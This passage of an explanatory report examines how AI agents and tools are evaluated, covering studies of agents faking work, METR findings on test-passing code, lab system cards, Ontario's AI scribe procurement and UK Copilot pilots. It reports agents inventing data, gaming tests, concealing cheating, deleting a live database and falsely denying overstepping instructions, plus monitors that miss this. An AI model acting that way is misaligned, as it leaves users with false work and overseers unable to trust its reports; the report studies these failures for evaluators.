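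A recording tool captured the people's every click and key press, along with screenshots. The researchers had the full log for OpenHands, but for ChatGPT Agent and Manus they had only the agent's running account of its thinking and pictures of its virtual computer, as a customer would see them. Software then split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, and a language model merged related fragments and labelled each step with its apparent purpose.

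Programs scored the work at several checkpoints in each task. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's, although most agents continued to the end of the task. Agents took 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed successfully. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents often prioritize apparent progress over correct work. They describe fabrication as common but don't give a rate, so their study is better evidence of how agents fake work than of how often they do it.

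### A spreadsheet of made-up bills

In one task, an agent had to turn scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't extract the figures from the images, something the human workers could do easily, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered them in an Excel file.

A tester would probably open the file first. The amounts are believable, and the agent has delivered what the user asked for. The tester can't tell a made-up amount, such as $84.20, from a real one without also opening the bill.

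Next, the tester might read the agent's account of the job. This agent never mentioned making up the numbers, even in the thoughts it recorded as it worked, so a summary based on those thoughts would describe ordinary data entry.

A tester who reads only the step labels in the activity log could still miss the problem. In one task, the labelling model described a step as creating a script "to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", but the agent had made up five entries and exported them to Excel. Wang and colleagues found that labels often repeated the user's instruction in this way, because agents rarely said when they deviated from it. The tester would have to open the script and check whether the amounts came from the images.

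A second AI model might not detect this either. The researchers had a language model judge whether the actions in each step matched the step's label, and it approved 95.6% of the agents' steps on average. But they had told it to accept any attempt to make progress towards the goal, and a script that fills a spreadsheet with made-up data might well count as one.

The agent could do the job. When the researchers gave it the procedure a human worker had followed, it opened the bills one by one and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. More detailed instructions may therefore prevent some fabrication, though giving a human worker's procedure to an agent that had got stuck navigating the files for another task made no difference.

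Wang and colleagues suspect that developers encourage fabrication when they reward agents for producing an output but don't check its quality or the steps behind it. Lang and colleagues describe much the same incentive in their analysis of raters who see only the final screen.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can run automated tests on an agent's code, which should make failures easier to catch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how reliable a pass is in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests, or proposed code changes, written by agents. Maintainers decide which changes become part of a project. Most of these changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real programming problems. Nobody told the maintainers whether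 a person or an AI had written them.

The maintainers also reviewed human changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this as the baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

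The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which the software's users would never see and which isn't corner-cutting. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. A change that passes its tests without solving the problem contains a silent error, like those that programmers missed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Here the maintainers could spot such errors because they knew the project and read the code.

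METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, but human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes fast progress since then, so current agents may well do better.

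METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found a wider gap with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 18 real programming tasks, 38% of the agent's runs passed the tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and judged none ready to use. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests would still need an average of 26 minutes of repairs. People took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch. All four solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and one had a fault in its main function.

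Automated tests also sometimes reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests taken from a particular code change can be too strict, because their writers meant them to check that change rather than every valid solution. METR's maintainers found that the tests rejected a valid solution for only one of the 27 problems they checked.

The maintainers' review was more thorough than the tests, but they were still judging finished code, which doesn't necessarily reveal where it came from. In the 2025 study, agents sometimes found the human solution on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and METR had to check their runs to exclude those cases. A copied solution could pass the tests and satisfy a maintainer without showing that the agent could solve the next problem.

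### Changes between model generations

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

METR later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found the highest rate of cheating of any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of these values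 reliable. A buyer who checked only whether the model finished its tasks would have judged it very differently from one who also checked how it finished them.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a safety report, that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more readily than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's examples included made-up research results, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI attributed the problem to overeagerness to finish and too permissive a reading of instructions, and advised users to supervise the agent's work, particularly on long coding jobs. Transformer doubts that this would protect people who don't know basic programming terms. The same doubt applies to acceptance tests in which office staff try out a coding agent.

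OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended on that reasoning, part of the drop could reflect missing evidence rather than better behaviour. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. In October 2026, it also reported that agents had overstepped routine instructions and that one had then falsely denied doing so.

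Anthropic has also reported improvement in its Claude models. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in important omissions, made-up inputs and misleading claims about the model's own actions. But Anthropic found a later version, Mythos 5.1, less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to tell low-harm lies.

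These results don't show a single trend because they measure different things. METR counted cheating on tests, OpenAI counted flags for several kinds of misbehaviour, and Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.1 concerned falsehoods the model was instructed to tell rather than claims to have finished a job. A buyer can't use these figures to estimate how often a current agent will report work it hasn't done. GPT-5.6 was worse than its predecessor in at least one respect and Astra then improved, so a sign-off for one version is weak evidence about the next.

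### Errors that carry over and control that returns too late

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (November 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. The incidents involved systems ranging from chatbots to agents that worked largely alone. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people.

When a chatbot makes such an error, somebody can usually still check the answer, but an agent may already have based its next steps on the error. Suppose an agent comparing suppliers reads a price in euros as pounds, ranks the wrong supplier first and drafts an order to that supplier. The order matches the ranking, and the ranking is correct for the prices the agent used, so a tester who sees only the order has no reason to suspect an earlier currency error.

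The error can also spread well beyond the person who might have caught it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent from Lovable, whose product builds applications, that reversed the logic of an access check, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went out with the fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

In another 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it. Highly autonomous agents accounted for 54 of these. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The user of such an agent may regain control only after the action has taken effect, when reviewing the work can't undo it.

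The 695 incidents come from public databases, so they can't show how often either problem occurs. Still, they reveal a weakness in user tests that end with a review of the output. A tester can reject a bad summary before anyone uses it, but if an agent has already deleted the wrong files, rejecting its final report won't restore them. Approval steps help only if they come before the action that matters. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that agents can bypass these steps and that people can start approving requests without scrutiny.

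### Faking, overconfident summaries and honest mistakes

An agent can give a false account of its work through an honest mistake as well as by faking, and a check that exposes faking may miss an honest mistake. The table shows three versions of the invoice job, in which an agent has to compare forty invoices with their purchase orders.

| Failure | What the agent did | What it reported | What would expose it |
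|---|---|---|---|
| Faking | Opened ten invoices | All forty match | Counting the invoices opened in the activity log |
| Overconfident summary | Opened all forty but compared only the totals | Every line of every invoice matches | Looking for a step that supports each claim |
| Honest mistake | Compared every line but misread a quantity of 17 as 11 | All forty match | Comparing the result with a reference answer |

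Testers can use these checks without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. If the agent opened every file but made an honest mistake, counting the opened files in the log would not reveal it. Comparing the agent's result with a reference answer exposes faked work only if the shortcut led to a wrong result.

Real cases can be harder to classify because the verdict may depend on what the agent disclosed. The web agent that estimated the price of a child's aquarium ticket acted reasonably if it clearly told the user the price was an estimate, but presenting it as a price from the website would be fabrication.

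To check for faking, testers need a log of the agent's actions, such as which files it opened and which commands it ran. The agent's written reasoning is a weaker substitute. The agent that made up the bills showed no sign of this in its written reasoning, and according to *Section 4a*, Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview even when its written reasoning showed none.

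### When a good result is enough

Many managers would say they don't care how an agent did a job as long as the result is good. People often judge a colleague's work this way, and for some tasks they are right to. If an agent designs a logo, the client can see the whole result and decide whether to use it. It makes little difference whether the agent drew the shapes or wrote a program to draw them, provided it didn't copy someone else's design.

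How an agent reached a result doesn't matter if someone can check everything important in the result and the agent did nothing else along the way, such as deleting files or sending out private data. Another case from Wang, Shao and colleagues is borderline. A user supplied company annual reports as PDF files, but the agent had trouble extracting the numbers, so it searched for such reports online and used those instead. Because the reports were public, the switch may only have taken extra time. If the files had been a company's internal accounts, the agent could not have found the right figures online, and a report based on other documents might still have looked finished.

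A correct result is also not enough when the user needs every item checked. Suppose all forty invoices in a trial match their purchase orders. An agent that opens only ten will give the same correct answer as one that opens all forty, and a tester who knows the answer will pass both. The difference will appear in a later month, when one of the unopened invoices is wrong.

The result can still expose the shortcut if the trial includes invoices that don't match. With one mismatch among the forty, an agent that opens ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it and passing anyway. With three mismatches, its chance of finding them all is about 1%. The activity log would show that the agent opened only ten, even if every invoice matched.

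Checking how an agent worked takes time, which reduces the savings from using it. Among the people whom Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded, those who handed whole tasks to AI tools worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used none. The researchers attribute this partly to the time spent checking and correcting the AI's work, and partly to the lower expertise of people who delegated everything. Organisations therefore have good reason to reserve close inspection for jobs like the invoices, where a correct answer can hide the fact that the agent skipped work.

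## Ontario's approval of AI note-takers for doctors

Close inspection protects an organisation only if the findings can change its decision. In Ontario, medical professionals inspected notes written by AI note-takers, usually called AI scribes, and found faults in notes from all 20 products the province later approved. A scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the doctor should check before saving.

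### The 2024 pilot

Before inviting bids, Ontario's Ministry of Health asked OntarioMD, which supports doctors' use of digital tools, to run a pilot testing whether scribes could reduce paperwork for family doctors and nurse practitioners. Nearly 1,000 clinicians expressed interest. The organisers enrolled 162, chosen to resemble the province's primary care workforce, and randomly assigned each of them one of three products. The Centre for Digital Health Evaluation's *Clinical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Technology to Reduce Administrative Burden* (2024) reports on 152 of them, who used a scribe in 17,415 consultations between March and July.

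These clinicians liked the scribes. By their own estimates, administrative work fell from 14.3 to 11.0 hours a week, and after-hours administration from 9.4 to 6.4. Of the clinicians, 75.7% reported less mental load during consultations, 58.6% reported better job satisfaction, and 82.3% wanted to keep using a scribe. One family doctor had no backlog of notes for the first time in more than 20 years and now planned to practise for at least another ten.

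The evaluators also timed nine clinicians in simulated consultations. Average documentation time fell from 329 seconds without a scribe to 100 seconds with one, a reduction of 69.5%. Most of the saving came during the visit, when typing dropped from 194 seconds to none. Typing after the visit fell only from 135 seconds to 99. These times included typing, writing and copying, but not time spent only reading the draft. A clinician who took two minutes to read each draft would lose about half of the 228 seconds saved.

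Policy Options (2026) reports that the Ontario Medical Association cites a provincial study showing 70% to 90% less documentation time. The pilot's figure falls just below that range and comes from nine people in a laboratory.

The Centre for Digital Health Evaluation acknowledges that its volunteers were looking for relief from paperwork and may have been unusually receptive. About half also considered themselves expert users of electronic medical records. But many were still learning to use the scribes, so the pilot may have understated the benefits.

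### What the pilot revealed about errors

Two thirds of the clinicians (65.8%) found the notes accurate, and 49.3% agreed that any errors were minor. They described problems with long visits covering several complaints, visits with more than two speakers, and physical examinations that the doctor didn't describe aloud. They said they always reviewed and edited the notes before saving them.

A doctor who was in the room can judge a note better than someone can judge the summary of a lease they have never read. But the clinicians said the scribes' notes were generally more detailed than notes they would have written from memory. They couldn't confirm details from memory that they had forgotten, so the extra detail that made the notes attractive also made them harder to check. None of the evaluation's methods compared notes from real consultations with what people had said.

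*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, by Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, describes a laboratory test in which the evaluators played four recorded consultations from a doctors' certification exam to six products. They compared the products' notes with the exact transcripts and physicians' notes that came with the recordings. No product was consistently free of errors, and all six left out relevant information. Some also lost detail, for example by turning "Colles fracture", a type of broken wrist, into "fracture" or "dog fracture".

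The Centre for Digital Health Evaluation used these results to rate three products' notes "excellent" and three "good". Ha and colleagues explain that "excellent" meant strong performance compared with the other products, not complete accuracy. Each rating averaged the scores for seven qualities, including accuracy, organisation and conciseness. On the three-point scale, a note that scored 1 for accuracy and 3 for everything else would average 2.7. One product consistently omitted new details about patients' social circumstances that were directly relevant to their illness, but the Centre still rated its notes "good".

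### The procurement test

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, then invited vendors to bid for a place on a list of approved scribes. Doctors could buy from the list but were free to choose other products. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a two-stage selection process. First, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Those that did so moved on to a scored evaluation, which included an accuracy test.

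For this test, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their AI scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and the government agency Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

Twelve of the 20 approved products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Seventeen products missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

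Ha and colleagues had found no errors in drug names when they tested scribes on four recordings. The two tests used different products and recordings, so they can't show whether scribes had become better or worse. But a buyer who ran only the earlier test could have concluded that scribes handle drug names well. The choice of test consultations may greatly affect how serious a scribe's faults appear.

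Vendors used their scribes to produce the notes on their own premises, without the evaluators watching, and signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could still have altered its notes or processed the recordings several times. Submitting the best of five attempts would have made a product look more reliable than it was, so errors may have been more common in ordinary use than in the test.

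Even so, the test met the first four conditions for stopping a bad system. Errors occurred, they appeared in the notes, and the evaluators noticed and reported them. The evaluators' comments were far more specific than those of OpenAI's expert testers. The Ontario test failed the fifth condition because the scoring gave accuracy so little weight in the decision.

### Twenty points out of 530

The table shows the maximum score for each criterion and the approved vendors' average.

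| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30.0% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 24.5% | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 17.5% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10.0% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 8.9% | 43 |
| Business terms, training and ease of use | 28 | 5.3% | 23 |
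| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 3.8% | 12 |
| **Total** | **530** | **100%** | **405** |

A vendor needed 371 of the 530 points, or 70%, and no criterion had a minimum score. Accuracy was worth 20 points, so a vendor that scored zero on it could still reach 510, or 96%.

Even an average approved vendor could have passed without any points for accuracy. The average score among approved vendors was 405 points, 12 of them for accuracy. Without those 12, a vendor would have had 393, still 22 more than it needed. The Auditor General of Ontario notes that a vendor could even have scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and system security together. Such a vendor could still have earned up to 407 points, enough to pass.

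Presence in Ontario, which covered matters such as ownership, local partnerships and the location of the headquarters, was worth 159 of the 530 points. A vendor with no points for it could reach at most 371, exactly the pass mark, so it would have needed a perfect score on everything else to win approval. A vendor with full marks for local presence could write useless notes, lose another 139 points elsewhere and still pass.

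These vendors are hypothetical, and the average accuracy score of 12 out of 20 suggests that most approved products did reasonably well by the evaluators' standard. A province may have good reasons to favour local suppliers. But adding the scores together is a problem because it lets a vendor make up for putting the wrong drug in a patient's record by having a local headquarters.

Giving accuracy more weight would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem. With a pass mark of 70%, a vendor with perfect scores on everything else could score zero for accuracy and still pass unless accuracy carried more than 30% of the points. A vendor with average scores on everything else would fail with a zero for accuracy once accuracy carried a little over 9% of the points. Requiring a minimum accuracy score would exclude both vendors, however much weight accuracy carried.

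### Relying on doctors to check

Ontario's minister for procurement, Stephen Crawford, replied that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. One physician interviewed in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) compared a scribe to dictation software, and another compared it to a medical student who writes notes in the clinic, because the doctor has to check the work in either case.

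The procurement test examined drafts, so the fact that 12 products wrote down the wrong drug does not mean that 12 patients had the wrong drug in their records. Doctors also catch some errors when they review the drafts. Glauser describes a geriatrician who corrected two of her scribe's mistakes: it recorded that a patient from Iran came from Iraq, and that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week didn't drink.

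However, these are only the errors he noticed. None of the replies included an estimate of how many errors remain after review, and in the experiments with planted errors, doctors often accepted wrong AI advice. Sometimes the patient finds the error instead. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) reports that a woman found a false statement about drug use in a medical letter.

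The comparison with a medical student is also limited because a supervisor can learn where a particular student is unreliable, but an AI scribe's weaknesses may change with an update.

Ontario had no routine way of knowing whether doctors checked the notes. OntarioMD had issued guidelines on reviewing them, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors did not have to confirm in the AI scribe that they had reviewed a note. Her report recommends adding this confirmation. It would remind doctors of their responsibility and leave a record, though a busy doctor could confirm without reading the note. To find out how well review works, the province would have to compare a sample of saved notes with recordings of the consultations.

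Crawford also defended the scribes by saying that they were saving doctors five to seven hours a week. Participants in the pilot reported saving a little over three hours, and a later national programme found a saving of about two. The College of Family Physicians of Canada's *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors* cites another survey that found about five, which gives his figure some support, but it also warns that most data from primary care are self-reported. None of these figures shows how much of the saving came from reviewing notes too quickly.

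### Newer models and no reported harm

Crawford also said the errors had appeared only during the province's review of the products, not when doctors used them. But such a test is meant to find errors before doctors rely on a product. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, replied that doctors were already using scribes. Her own doctor had one, and she had asked for the transcript to be checked after her visit.

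Others objected that the findings were out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk says newer and better systems have appeared since the 2024 tests. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting at which Spence presented the audit, says the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. Whichever date is right, current products are probably better, but neither Falk nor the physicians cited a new test of the 20 approved products.

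More recent evidence suggests that serious errors persist. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a preprint from August 2026 in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one simulated visit, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace, but the scribe's note listed the thumb splint as applied. A doctor who remembers discussing the splint might easily miss the error.

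Even if every approved scribe is now much better, Supply Ontario couldn't have known that when it approved them. Later improvement is a good reason to test the scribes again, but it doesn't justify a scoring system in which accuracy hardly mattered.

Falk's stronger argument is that without a formal programme, clinicians would turn to consumer tools that nobody manages. An incident in the audit supports him. In September 2024, before the approved list took effect, an unapproved AI transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded patient information discussed in a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Rejecting all 20 products could have led to more such incidents. But Supply Ontario could have approved them on condition that the vendors fixed the most serious errors and passed a second test.

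*Double Checking Doctor Notes*, an article by the law firm Gluckstein, says that officials knew of no reports of patient harm linked to the AI scribes used by roughly 5,000 Ontario physicians. With that many users, frequent and obvious injuries would probably have come to light, but less obvious harm might not have. If a note leaves out a patient's depression, another doctor may choose a treatment months later without knowing that anything is missing. Neither the patient nor that doctor would have a reason to report the scribe.

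### What Supply Ontario agreed to change

Supply Ontario accepted most of the recommendations, but some of its commitments were weaker than what the Auditor General of Ontario had asked for.

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight | Disagrees, because it considers the combined weight of its mandatory and scored criteria appropriate |
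| Set minimum scores for these criteria | Agrees to set minimum thresholds in future |
| Make scribes ask doctors to confirm their review | Agrees, and will study with vendors whether this is feasible |
| Obtain independent security reports every year | Agrees, and has added this to current contracts |
| Require evidence of bias testing or test for bias itself | Agrees to require test results from vendors |
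| Require live demonstrations | Agrees, but will only "consider" using them |

Supply Ontario's defence of the weights depends on the mandatory criteria in the first stage, which offer little protection if the buyer doesn't check them. Vendors met these criteria by declaring their own compliance. All 20 approved vendors declared that their products produced comprehensive notes, but 17 of the products then missed mental-health details.

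The minimum thresholds are the more important concession because they could remove the main fault in the scoring. But Supply Ontario said they were meant to emphasise security and privacy controls, and didn't mention accuracy. A minimum accuracy score might also let through a product that records the wrong drug if the rest of the note earned enough points, so the threshold would have to apply to that error specifically.

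In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use scribes, argue that Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' unverified claims, particularly about security, is more troubling than the audit's finding of invented content. Eleven of the 20 vendors had supplied no independent security audit or certification. Doctors had heard that approved scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions, so they could reasonably have assumed that someone had screened out inaccurate products. Raza and Spithoff want Supply Ontario to apply these lessons before it buys a province-wide medical record system.

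### Developments since the audit

Buyers can evaluate scribes more directly, as a later national programme did. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded agency, offered primary care clinicians free one-year licences for scribes from approved vendors. The programme drew on Ontario's work, but according to the C.D. Howe Institute, its advisory group also took part in testing and live demonstrations.

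In June, Canada Health Infoway (2026) published the results of an evaluation of 12,019 enrolled clinicians by the team that had evaluated Ontario's pilot. More than 90% of the clinicians who answered agreed that scribes added value to their practice, and almost 80% reported lower mental load. They estimated saving 1.11 hours a week during working hours and nearly another hour outside them.

The evaluators also reviewed patients' charts from some Ontario practices and found that the completeness of the notes had risen from 92.9% to 95.5%. This is better evidence than an opinion survey, and it suggests that AI scribes may leave out less than doctors writing their own notes. But a complete note can still be inaccurate, because every section can be filled in even if the note lists an invented blood test or the wrong drug.

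The Ontario Medical Association was still promoting scribes in November 2026, in *Less typing, more focus on patient care*, but in December *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026) urged patients to refuse them. The government says it has already acted on some of the audit's recommendations. Spence's office follows up after two and five years, so its first check is due in 2028. By February 2026, clinicians in the national programme alone were using scribes in about 1.2 million consultations a month.

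## Office assistant pilots that measured satisfaction and time saved

Ontario tested the accuracy of AI note-takers but gave the results little weight, while the UK government's large pilots of a general office assistant hardly tested accuracy. The UK pilots mainly asked staff how satisfied they were and how much time they had saved, much as Ontario's earlier pilot had asked doctors. Good answers can lead to very wide adoption. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, reports that the rollout followed a trial with 30,000 people and a reported saving of 43 minutes a day.

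### Four pilots of the same product

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. It drafts text, summarises meetings and answers questions using files the user is allowed to open. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial across 12 UK government organisations. Two of them also published their own evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The three UK results therefore overlap and aren't independent confirmations. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) describes an earlier trial in Australia.

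| Pilot | Licences | Length | Source of the time figure | Reported saving | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, cross-government | 20,000 | 3 months | One estimate per person, in bands | 26 minutes a day | Users' opinions |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | 3 months | Diaries of individual tasks | Between 0.6 hours lost and 1.3 hours saved per task | Users' opinions, plus blind scoring of work by 11 people |
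| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 6 months | Survey answers compared with those of non-users | 19 minutes a day | Users' opinions |
| Australian government | 5,765 | 6 months | Users' estimates | Up to an hour a day | Users' opinions |

The Australian licence count comes from iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*. FST, a trade publication, reports that the trial was open to more than 7,600 staff, and that 69% noticed faster work and 61% noticed better quality. The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results* adds that more than 2,000 participants gave feedback, though some questions received only a few hundred answers.

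### Where the minutes came from

The figure of 26 minutes a day comes from a single survey question; nobody timed the work. Towards the end of the cross-government trial, users chose a band for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. In UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), a minister said the experiment had used a "robust methodology", but the Government Digital Service warned readers to consider the savings alongside other research on the value of self-reported time data.

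The average also covers only the 7,115 people who answered. If the other licence holders had saved no time, the average across all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. That assumption is unreasonably pessimistic, since about 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once a month, but it shows how much the average could change depending on the people who didn't reply.

The Department for Business and Trade asked staff to keep a diary for one week in November 2024, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department received 300 usable diaries covering 1,424 tasks. Some people had entered minutes where the form asked for hours, so analysts checked the extreme values and removed those that looked like mistakes.

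The analysts also counted time as lost if someone hadn't used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis and from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting a document. For generating images, it turned a saving of 1.5 hours into a loss of half an hour. A survey that covers only how much time Copilot saved may therefore count time spent on images nobody needed as a benefit.

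Even the corrected figures depend on guesses about how long each task would have taken otherwise. They may also include time saved by checking less. Staff said they spent less time on quality assurance for 51% of the emails and 48% of the meeting summaries they produced with Copilot. They may have checked less because the drafts were better or because they trusted the drafts too much, and there is no way to tell which from the diaries.

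The Department for Work and Pensions tried to reduce a different bias by also surveying 2,535 people who had no licence. It compared the two groups' answers after adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, among other things. Its estimate of 19 minutes saved a day may not measure the same thing as the cross-government figure, although the two numbers are close. The 19 minutes seems to be an average across eight kinds of task rather than a daily total, because the department also reports savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails.

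The comparison group makes this the better study of perceived benefits. But licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, the department had no measurements from before the trial, and every outcome was self-reported. This included accuracy, with 85% of users rating Copilot's meeting notes good or very good. Like the Ontario doctors, these users were probably judging the notes from memory.

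### When observers timed and marked the work

Unlike the other UK evaluations, the Department for Business and Trade's also observed 11 people doing set tasks. Three people with Copilot and three without analysed a fictional dataset and made a slide about it. Another three with Copilot and two without summarised two reports and wrote an email about them. The department timed everyone from recordings, and a second analyst marked the work from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

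| Task | Average time with Copilot | Average time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel analysis | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Summary of reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Copilot users wrote summaries faster and more accurately. On the Excel task they were slower and less accurate, yet the diaries had shown an average saving of more than half an hour on data analysis, and staff had been satisfied with at least 74% of those tasks. The slides were also inaccurate, but the diaries had given some warning of this, because staff were satisfied with only 54% of their presentation tasks. Poor work is easier to see on a slide than in a spreadsheet, where a wrong total may look correct.

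With two or three people in each group, one weak Excel user could account for much of a difference, and the department rightly calls the results supplementary. But it concludes that the observed sessions showed similar trends to the diaries, and that bias therefore had little effect on the time savings, even though it also reports that the Excel and PowerPoint results conflict with the diaries. The groups are too small to establish how fast Copilot is, but the exercise took only 11 sessions of up to an hour each, plus marking. A larger version would have been feasible in a pilot with 1,000 licences.

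### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's randomised trial from early 2025 is stronger evidence that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

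The slowdown finding is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported a later experiment in which developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part or had withheld tasks to avoid working without AI. Models have also improved quickly since then.

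The gap between belief and measurement still matters for pilots. These developers knew their projects well and had just finished the tasks, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. We can't infer from sixteen developers how far off civil servants' estimates are, or even whether they are too high. But if a decision depends on whether an assistant saves 26 minutes or nine, an organisation would do well to time some of the work.

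### What a count of noticed fabrications can show

The Department for Business and Trade asked users whether they had "encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact". Of the 300 people who returned diaries, 22% said yes, 43% said no, 11% didn't know, 22% gave no answer and 3% hadn't used Copilot. The Government Digital Service did not publish a count like this for the cross-government trial, but it reported that some users worried about incorrect information.

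The question measured how many people noticed false statements, not how many answers contained them. Someone who found one false statement in three months counts the same as someone who found 30, and a user who accepted ten invented figures without suspicion would truthfully answer no. The 22% is therefore not an error rate, and the 43% does not show that Copilot was accurate for almost half of its users.

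The survey figure is a poor measure of accuracy, as a rough calculation shows. Users in this pilot took an average of 72 actions with Copilot. If every user took exactly 72, 0.7% of the outputs contained a false statement, and users noticed half of those, about 22% of users would notice at least one. The share would be the same if 7% of the outputs contained a false statement and users noticed only one in 20, even though the assistant would be making ten times as many errors.

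In interviews, some people said they didn't check every output, especially if they weren't going to share it. If the department had persuaded them to check, the share reporting false information would probably have risen even with no change in Copilot. Reports also depended on the task. People who only asked Copilot to polish the tone of their own emails reported no fabrications, perhaps because it had little need to add facts.

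The department nevertheless concludes from the diaries and interviews that the outputs were mostly accurate. That may well be true, but neither source could establish it.

### Accuracy measured separately at GOV.UK Chat

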